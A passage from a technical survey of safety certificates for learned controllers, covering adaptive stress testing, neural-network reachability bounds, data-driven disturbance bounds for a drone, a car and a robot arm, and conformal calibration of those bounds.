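Oh and colleagues prove a limited form of robustness. If the learned disturbance policy is the worst among all policies with similar network parameters, a control that passes the filter's check also passes it for those similar policies. But the guarantee may not cover a very different policy, such as one that pushes from the opposite side. Even against the same adversary, with no failures in 50 independent runs in the test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

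### Searching for likely failures

An adversary with only a pointwise bound may find failures that would almost never happen in practice. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a fixed system fail. The designer specifies a probability distribution for the disturbances. At each step, the search receives a reward equal to the log probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The rewards add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely failure scores highest.

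If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, each disturbance w contributes a constant minus w²/(2σ²) to the log probability density of the sequence. For a fixed number of steps, the most likely failure is then the one with the least disturbance energy (the sum of w²), which LEAP-CBF also estimates when effort is the square of the disturbance. In the running example with the policy −2x cut off at ±4, this energy approaches 12 over long horizons. With σ = 1, a sequence with energy 12 has about 1/400 of the probability density of a sequence with no disturbance.

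Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Their search chose the random events in simulated encounters and found sequences that ended in a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A later version of the search looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not.

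For a system that cannot avoid every failure, a list of likely failures is more useful to engineers than a single extreme case. But how the failures rank depends on the assumed distribution, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Adaptive stress testing also leaves the controller unchanged, unlike adversarial training, so engineers must decide how to fix the problems it finds.

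### What can be proved about a learned controller

A proof has to cover all the allowed disturbances, including those no search has tried. The tube filter in the ISAACS experiments aims to do this by checking a tube around the learned policy's trajectory, like the learned predictive filter described earlier. If the tube avoids failure for a lookahead of H steps, the theorem guarantees safety for at least H + 1 steps. The theorem requires a bound on the error from linearising the car's equations, but Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance bound by 5 per cent instead. The 100 per cent safe rate therefore does not demonstrate the full guarantee.

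Shen and Chou analyse the network directly. A common building block of neural networks outputs z if its input z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is known to lie between −1 and 3, the output is always between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. Combining such bounds through all the layers bounds the control above and below by linear functions of the state.

The analysis needs to keep track of how u depends on the state x. Suppose that in the running example x lies between −1 and 1, there is no disturbance, and the network gives exactly u = −1.5x. If the analysis records only that u lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the bound on the next state is −3.5 to 3.5. With the linear relation, the next state is 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

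Shen and Chou alternate between bounding the network's control and computing all the states the system can reach before the next update. The resulting sets also cover the moments between updates. Training the controller to keep these sets small reduced tracking accuracy only slightly. Over longer horizons, though, the bounds can grow very quickly. In a quadrotor test that extended the horizon up to five times, the analysis gave infinitely large sets for 42 per cent of the trajectories. Splitting the initial range of roll, pitch and yaw angles into smaller parts reduced this to 24 per cent. Among the trajectories with finite sets at the longest horizon, the median volume was 18.6 times that of a set estimated by sampling, and splitting reduced this ratio to 6.2.

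As in their planner, only the initial state is uncertain. The guarantees cover only the model used in the calculation, so a learned model needs a separate bound on its error.

Another kind of certificate deals with errors in the controller's observations. The system follows its normal equations, but the policy receives x_k + δ_k instead of the true state x_k. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, limit the total size of the errors δ over the horizon to a budget ε and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance.

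The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy uses it. A small error then only slightly changes the distribution of what the policy sees. When the budget is a sum of absolute errors, the probability of any event can change by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.05, the value used for a simulated lunar lander, a budget of 0.05 gives a maximum change of 38 percentage points. If the return always lies between 0 and 1, its expected value can therefore fall by at most 0.38. At a budget of 0.25, the maximum change is almost 99 points and the bound says very little. The algorithm estimates the performance without errors from simulated runs, so the final bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

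Li, Panda and Xiang also allow for aversion to risk by replacing the expected return E[R] with

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where β is a negative number.

This lowers the score of a policy that occasionally does very badly. For example, a policy that earns 10 in 99 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest has an expected return of 9.9, but with β = −0.5 its score is about 8.2. In the lunar lander test, changing the training value of β from −0.3 to −0.7 raised the certified bound, even when the bound was on the ordinary expected return. The bound fell at −0.8.

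A machine-repair example helps explain this pattern. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision. A policy that is too risk-averse makes many unnecessary repairs.

The derivation assumes that the adversary applies the whole error budget to the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that an early error affects everything that follows, and they cite earlier work that reduces a general adversary to this case for expected total reward. They don't prove the same reduction for their risk-averse score, so the risk-averse certificate is less general than its stated budget suggests.

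If the reachable sets avoid failure, every run of the model that starts in the allowed region is safe until the end of the horizon. A lower bound on the expected return still allows individual runs to fail. If the return is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, a certified lower bound of 0.9 means that up to 10 per cent of runs may fail. However, the return bound needs only simulated runs, while the reachable-set calculation needs equations for the system and access to the controller's network.

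## Setting the disturbance bound from data: a drone, a car and a robot arm

A worst-case certificate no longer applies if the real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, but too wide a bound may leave no safe control. In the running example, x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k + w_k with |u| ≤ 4, the largest interval in which a controller can keep x forever is |x| ≤ 3 when the disturbance bound is 1 and |x| ≤ 2 when it is 2. With any larger bound, no such interval exists.

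Three studies from August to October 2026 use measurements to avoid guessing the disturbance bound. They use the measurements in different parts of their methods, and none gives a guarantee as strong as the worst-case one.

### A drone that re-estimates its disturbances

In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor through a model canyon in their laboratory. The canyon walls reflect the air from the rotors, so the disturbance grows as the passage narrows. A neural network was learning to fly the drone, and at each step a safety check selected either the network's action or a conventional controller's. The network trained only on the steps where its action passed the check, so an overcautious check also slowed the learning.

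After each step, the computer subtracts the state its model predicted from the state it measured, and records the difference as the disturbance. A linear regression, updated in flight, uses the recent states, controls and disturbances to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next N steps. The disturbance set is the mean plus or minus three standard deviations.

The check then computes all the states the drone could reach within N steps under the proposed action. It represents this region with zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat faces that a computer can combine quickly enough to repeat the calculation during flight. The action passes if the region contains no obstacle and the drone could return from anywhere in it to its current state.

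The researchers made five flights with this method and five with fixed worst-case bounds. In the canyon, the check passed an average of 63.1 per cent of the network's actions with the learned bounds and 24.99 per cent with the fixed ones.

These figures measure how permissive the check is, not whether its decisions were correct. Setting the disturbance to zero would probably have raised the pass rate further. Hadjiloizou and colleagues don't report how often the real disturbance left the predicted band, which would be more informative. They do say the method doesn't cover a person abruptly pushing the drone. The backup controller also comes from a model without disturbances, so the action that replaces a rejected one isn't necessarily safe.

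A further problem is that an estimated bound can be correct when the controller starts using it but too small later, which invalidates the certificate. In the running example, suppose calm air lowers the estimated bound from 1 to 0.5, which widens the certified interval from |x| ≤ 3 to |x| ≤ 3.5. If the controller lets the state reach 3.5 and gusts of 1 then return, the state goes to 4, 5, 7 and 11 even with full braking.

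### A car certificate with friction as an input

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) separate the disturbance from conditions that stay constant during a drive. They train one network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs value for a car with eight state variables over a 12-second horizon. The network's inputs are the state, the shape of the track ahead, a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0, and a disturbance scale between 0 and 1. The car fails if its centre of gravity leaves the track.

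Friction stays fixed over the horizon, so the certificate doesn't have to allow for friction that jumps at every instant. Allowing for such jumps made the earlier analysis of a spring with unknown stiffness far too pessimistic. However, treating friction as fixed requires someone to supply the right value.

To test the effect of a wrong friction value, the researchers simulated 81 combinations of true and assumed friction, with 30 runs each. Without a filter, the task controller always drove the car off the track. With the right value, the filter kept the car on the track in every run, and errors of up to about 0.1 did no harm. But when the true friction was 0.92, violations occurred in 43 per cent of runs if the assumed value was 0.2 too high and in 40 per cent if it was 0.2 too low. With errors of 0.3 in either direction, roughly 90 per cent of runs failed.

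Underestimating friction is dangerous because corrections suited to a slippery road can take a car with more grip off the track. Widening the disturbance set is cautious because the wider set includes the narrower one, but a controller designed for low friction doesn't also account for higher friction. Overestimating friction is still the worse mistake when grip is poor. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, assuming 0.92 caused violations in 73 per cent of runs, while assuming 0.52 caused them in 17 per cent.

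One remedy is to use the lowest safety value over a range of friction coefficients. With a range of 10 per cent on either side of the true value, the simulated car never left the track. In theory, this minimum can still be too optimistic, because each safety value is calculated for a controller that knows the friction. A controller without that knowledge may be unable to keep the system safe, as in the example of the motor whose wiring may be reversed.

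Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car on a dry test area. A professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor, reaching 20.8 metres per second and accelerations of about 1 g. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time, and the car's centre of gravity stayed inside the corridor in every session, including those where the assumed friction value was varied from 0.80 to 1.00. The researchers had identified the surface's value as 0.92. In the car, they didn't test 0.72 or 1.12, the nearest values at which the simulated car had failed.

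The disturbance scale itself didn't come from data. For autonomous laps on the same test area, the researchers set it to 0.6, which at 13 metres per second allows a sideways push of up to 2.5 metres per second. Measured accelerations differed from the model's by as much as 3.2 metres per second squared, but the study doesn't show that a scale of 0.6 covers this model error. Sahin and colleagues describe their certificate as uncertified and report its success as an experimental result.

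### Disturbances inside a world model

Even defining the disturbance is hard for a robot that works from camera images. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies an arm that serves a fried egg by sliding it from a spatula onto a plate. Whether the egg slides or flips over depends partly on friction, which the cameras can't show. The robot predicts the outcome with a world model, a neural network that compresses the images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state. No number in the latent state directly represents friction.

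Their method, LUCID, defines the disturbance as a change to the predicted distribution. As in a robust Markov decision process, an adversary chooses the distribution, not the outcome. Its choice p must be close to the predicted distribution q:

D(p‖q) = the average of log(p/q) under p ≤ ε.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the distributions that satisfy the inequality form a ball of radius ε around the prediction. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, D is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². A radius of 2 therefore allows the adversary to move the prediction by up to two standard deviations, so the allowed change grows with the model's uncertainty.

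The ball can still contain impossible outcomes. A world model may give high probability to latent states that correspond to no real scene, and an adversary trained to cause failure will exploit them. Seo and Bajcsy therefore train a second model to score how unfamiliar a latent state is compared with the training data. The adversary's distribution may give only a small probability to states that score above a threshold. In practice, training enforces both this limit and the ball through penalties, so the adversary can still exceed them. Adversarial training then produces the safety value and the fallback policy.

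The researchers tested the disturbance set on a simulated car near a round obstacle. The car moves at 1 metre per second, with disturbances of up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis. The world model receives only images, but the researchers could compute the true unsafe set on a grid.

| Disturbance set | Safe states classified as unsafe | Unsafe states classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None (average prediction) | 0.0% | 33.7% |
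| Calibrated ball with exclusion | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the radius | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the radius | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibrated ball without exclusion | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary distance instead of divergence | 0.1% | 25.0% |

The result is very sensitive to the radius ε. For bell curves of equal width, doubling ε increases the largest allowed shift by only 41 per cent, but in this test it made the filter reject almost three quarters of the safe states. With ordinary distance, the filter was too lenient here, but it rejected 79 per cent of the safe states in a second test, where the disturbance could reverse the steering.

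### Choosing the radius by conformal prediction

Seo and Bajcsy set the radius by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. It needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The designer sets aside n calibration runs that the model hasn't trained on, gives each an error score, and sorts the scores. For a miss rate of at most α, the bound is the k-th smallest score, where

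k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Independent runs from the same distribution are exchangeable.

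For the simulated car, n was 1,000 and α was 0.01, so the bound was the 991st smallest score. The robot arm had only 50 calibration runs, too few for a 99 per cent guarantee because k would be 51. The highest guarantee possible with 50 runs is 50/51, or about 98 per cent.

These percentages are averages over possible calibration sets. With 50 runs and α = 0.05, one set in 20 gives a bound so small that its true coverage is below about 91 per cent. The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If 5 per cent of spatulas are unusually sticky, a 95 per cent bound could fail on every one of them.

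Conformal prediction also requires the designer to choose α, and the radius depends on that choice. In the table, the radius for α = 0.01 did better than half or twice that radius, but this doesn't show that calibration always finds a good compromise. Even with this radius, the filter classified 6.6 per cent of unsafe states as safe, because a correct disturbance set doesn't prevent errors in the networks that compute the value.

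### Coverage per step and over the horizon

A bound that holds at each step with 95 per cent probability may be of little use over a horizon of many steps. If the steps are independent, it holds for all of 20 steps with probability 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. The drone's band of three standard deviations has the same problem. If the disturbance followed a bell curve whose mean and spread the regression predicted exactly, the band would cover 99.73 per cent of values. At 50 independent steps per second, the disturbance would have an 87 per cent chance of staying in the band for a whole second.

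If the steps are not independent, coverage over the horizon can be even lower. Suppose that in every run the disturbance exceeds the bound at exactly one of the 20 steps, with each step equally likely. The bound then holds with 95 per cent probability at each step, but it never holds for a whole run.

The union bound covers all such cases, because the probability of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the probabilities at the separate steps. For 95 per cent coverage over 20 steps, it is enough to have a miss rate of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or 99.75 per cent coverage, at each step. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses this argument to bound a prediction several steps ahead. If each step can multiply an existing error by L and add at most q, the total error after k steps is at most q(1 + L + ... + L^(k-1)). This bound exceeds a million times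 q after 20 steps for L = 2, as in the running example without feedback, but stays below 2q however many steps there are for L = 0.5, as with the tube controller's feedback.

A better method is to score each run by its largest error. The largest error is below the bound exactly when every error is, so one calibration covers the whole run. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) includes proofs for both methods. Calibrating each step at 99.75 per cent takes at least 399 runs, while calibrating the largest error at 95 per cent takes at least 19. Seo and Bajcsy use the largest error, so they also don't have to treat successive steps as exchangeable. Their guarantee covers a run only up to the length of the calibration runs, although their safety value is for an infinite horizon.

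Some methods guarantee less. Adaptive conformal inference widens the bound after a miss and narrows it after a success, so that the long-run miss rate approaches α. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies this to latent disturbances and bounds the fraction of steps at which the error exceeds the radius. One term in that bound is

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ),

where T is the number of steps and λ controls how fast the radius adapts. For α = λ = 0.05, this term is 0.02 over 1,000 steps but 1 over 20 steps, where the bound therefore guarantees nothing. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) likewise promises a long-run proportion, so that early tasks in effect calibrate the filter for later ones. That is little help if the first miss is a crash.

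### The robot arm

The egg-serving robot was a Franka Research 3 arm. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They trained the world model on 900 runs in which a person controlled the arm. A run failed if the egg fell on the table or landed upside down.

To test the safety filter, LUCID, the researchers replayed the commands from 20 successful and 30 failed runs on all three surfaces. The comparison filter used the same world model but averaged over its predictions. LUCID cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. It had fewer failures on all three surfaces, whereas the comparison filter worked well on only some.

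They also used the learned disturbance to choose between actions. The robot policy π0.5 proposed eight sequences of 16 actions, and the arm carried out the one with the best predicted outcome under the disturbance. The success rate rose from 35 to 70 per cent, or from 7 to 14 successes with 20 trials per method. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Choosing by the average prediction brought no improvement.

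In a simulated task, the arm had to slide one block onto another. With one task policy, LUCID reduced failures from 54 to 19 per cent and raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent. When the filter did not exclude unfamiliar states, it prevented the robot from ever finishing. In another test, the researchers replayed 100 successful runs under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. LUCID prevented failure under all 20 conditions for 77 of the runs, compared with 11 for the filter based on average predictions.

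These are good results for a task with no usable equations of motion. Seo and Bajcsy also prove that the exact robust value never overestimates safety if the true latent dynamics always lie in the disturbance set. But the set can't contain an outcome that the world model never learned to represent, such as what happens on a surface very different from those in the training data.

### When the controller changes the data

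People controlled the arm in the calibration runs, but the filter then supervised other policies and overrode some of their actions. A new controller may take the system to states that the calibration runs seldom visited, so the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

The running example shows how this can invalidate a certificate. Suppose the true coefficient is 2.05 instead of 2 and there is no other disturbance, so the model error is 0.05|x|. If a cautious controller kept the state within 1 of zero in every calibration run, the largest recorded error is 0.05. With this bound, the certified interval is |x| ≤ 3.95. A new controller relies on that interval and lets the state reach 3.9, where the error is almost 0.2. Even with full braking, the state leaves the limits at the sixth step. The certificate fails because the conformal bound, though correct for the cautious controller,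 was applied to one that reaches larger states.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem with a car and a pedestrian. People crossing in front of a slow car stay close to their predicted paths, so the planner reduces the clearance it requires and speeds the car up. The higher speed then changes how the pedestrians behave.

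Their solution is to change the policy gradually and widen the bound each time. If q is the calibrated error under the old policy, the radius for the new one is

q + β × (the largest change in the control at any step),

where β limits how far a change in the car's controls can move the pedestrian. Suppose q is 1.2 metres and β is 0.3 metres for each metre per second squared of acceleration. A new plan that accelerates by up to 1 metre per second squared more than the old one then needs a radius of 1.5 metres. After driving with the new plan, the car recalibrates and can change the policy again.

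This preserves the guarantee, but it requires a safe starting policy and a known β, and β is not known for pedestrians. If small deviations grow at every step, β also increases exponentially with the horizon. The method also needs a lot of data. Its formula subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the allowed miss rate α to account for an unlucky calibration set. With α = 0.05 and 99 per cent confidence, the result is positive only if each policy has more than 921 runs.

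Another approach is to reweight the old runs by how likely they would be under the new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) takes this approach, unlike methods that only react to misses, but acknowledges that the necessary probability ratios are hard to evaluate in high dimensions. Reweighting also can't help if the old runs never visited the new states.

The simplest option is to test the finished controller. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) runs the final filtered policy from random starting states and counts failures. If 300 runs produce no failures, the probability of a safe run is at least 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Any later change to the controller requires new runs, and the starting states must come from the conditions in which the controller will be used.

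A further difficulty for LUCID is that its adversary steers the predicted runs towards unusual outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that coverage may weaken as these predictions move away from the calibration data.

### A finite-horizon certificate from disturbance samples

Wu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming that the equations of motion are known and that the disturbance doesn't depend on the state. Samples of the disturbance then remain valid in any state the system reaches. The samples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the disturbances in actual use.

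From M sampled disturbances, they compute a barrier function h that is zero or negative outside the permitted region. At every permitted state, h must meet the same kind of condition as in the barrier filters, with β(r) = γr for some γ between 0 and 1. The condition has to hold only for the sampled disturbances.

The certified set contains the permitted states where h is positive. A sampled disturbance can't push the system out of this set, but a new one might. Here ε limits the probability that this happens in one step, and 1 − δ is again the confidence over the draw of the samples. If h is a weighted sum of m fixed functions, it is enough to have

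M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence 1 − δ, the system then stays in the set for N steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^N.

One of their examples has two state variables, which must stay inside a circle of radius 1, and a disturbance between −0.6 and 0.6. A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, so for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the formula requires 4,382 samples. The probability of staying safe for five steps is then at least 0.99^5, or about 95.1 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Over 20 steps the guarantee falls to 82 per cent, and restoring it to 95 per cent would take about 17,100 samples.

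The set certified from samples filled 65 per cent of the circle. A worst-case calculation found no set with a polynomial of degree four, and with degree eight it found a set that filled 45 per cent. The worst-case method does less well here because it guards against values that almost never occur. The disturbance follows a narrow bell-shaped distribution, and its limits are more than six standard deviations from the mean. With ε = 0.5 the sampled set grows to 86 per cent of the circle, but the five-step guarantee drops to 3 per cent.

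For a model of a jet engine, the sampling method found no certified set even for ε = 0.99. Wu and colleagues then used a condition on the average of h instead of its value for every sample. This gave useful bounds, but only for one step ahead.

Independence matters most when collecting the samples, because thousands of readings from one windy afternoon may contain only a few separate gusts. During operation, dependence between steps lowers the guarantee only slightly if each disturbance, taken alone, still has the sampled distribution. In the proof, one set of harmless disturbances works for all certified states, so by the union bound all N disturbances are harmless with probability at least 1 − Nε. For 20 steps, this is 80 per cent, compared with 82 per cent under independence.

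An adversary violates the assumption more seriously because it can choose a rare disturbance every time. In the running example, suppose disturbances are normally at most 0.5, but a gust of 3 occurs once in 10,000 steps. There is a 65 per cent chance that 4,382 samples contain no gust, and the certificate may then cover |x| ≤ 3.5. The guarantee is still correct for random disturbances, but an adversary that can produce the gust at will can drive the state from zero out of the limits in four steps, as shown earlier.
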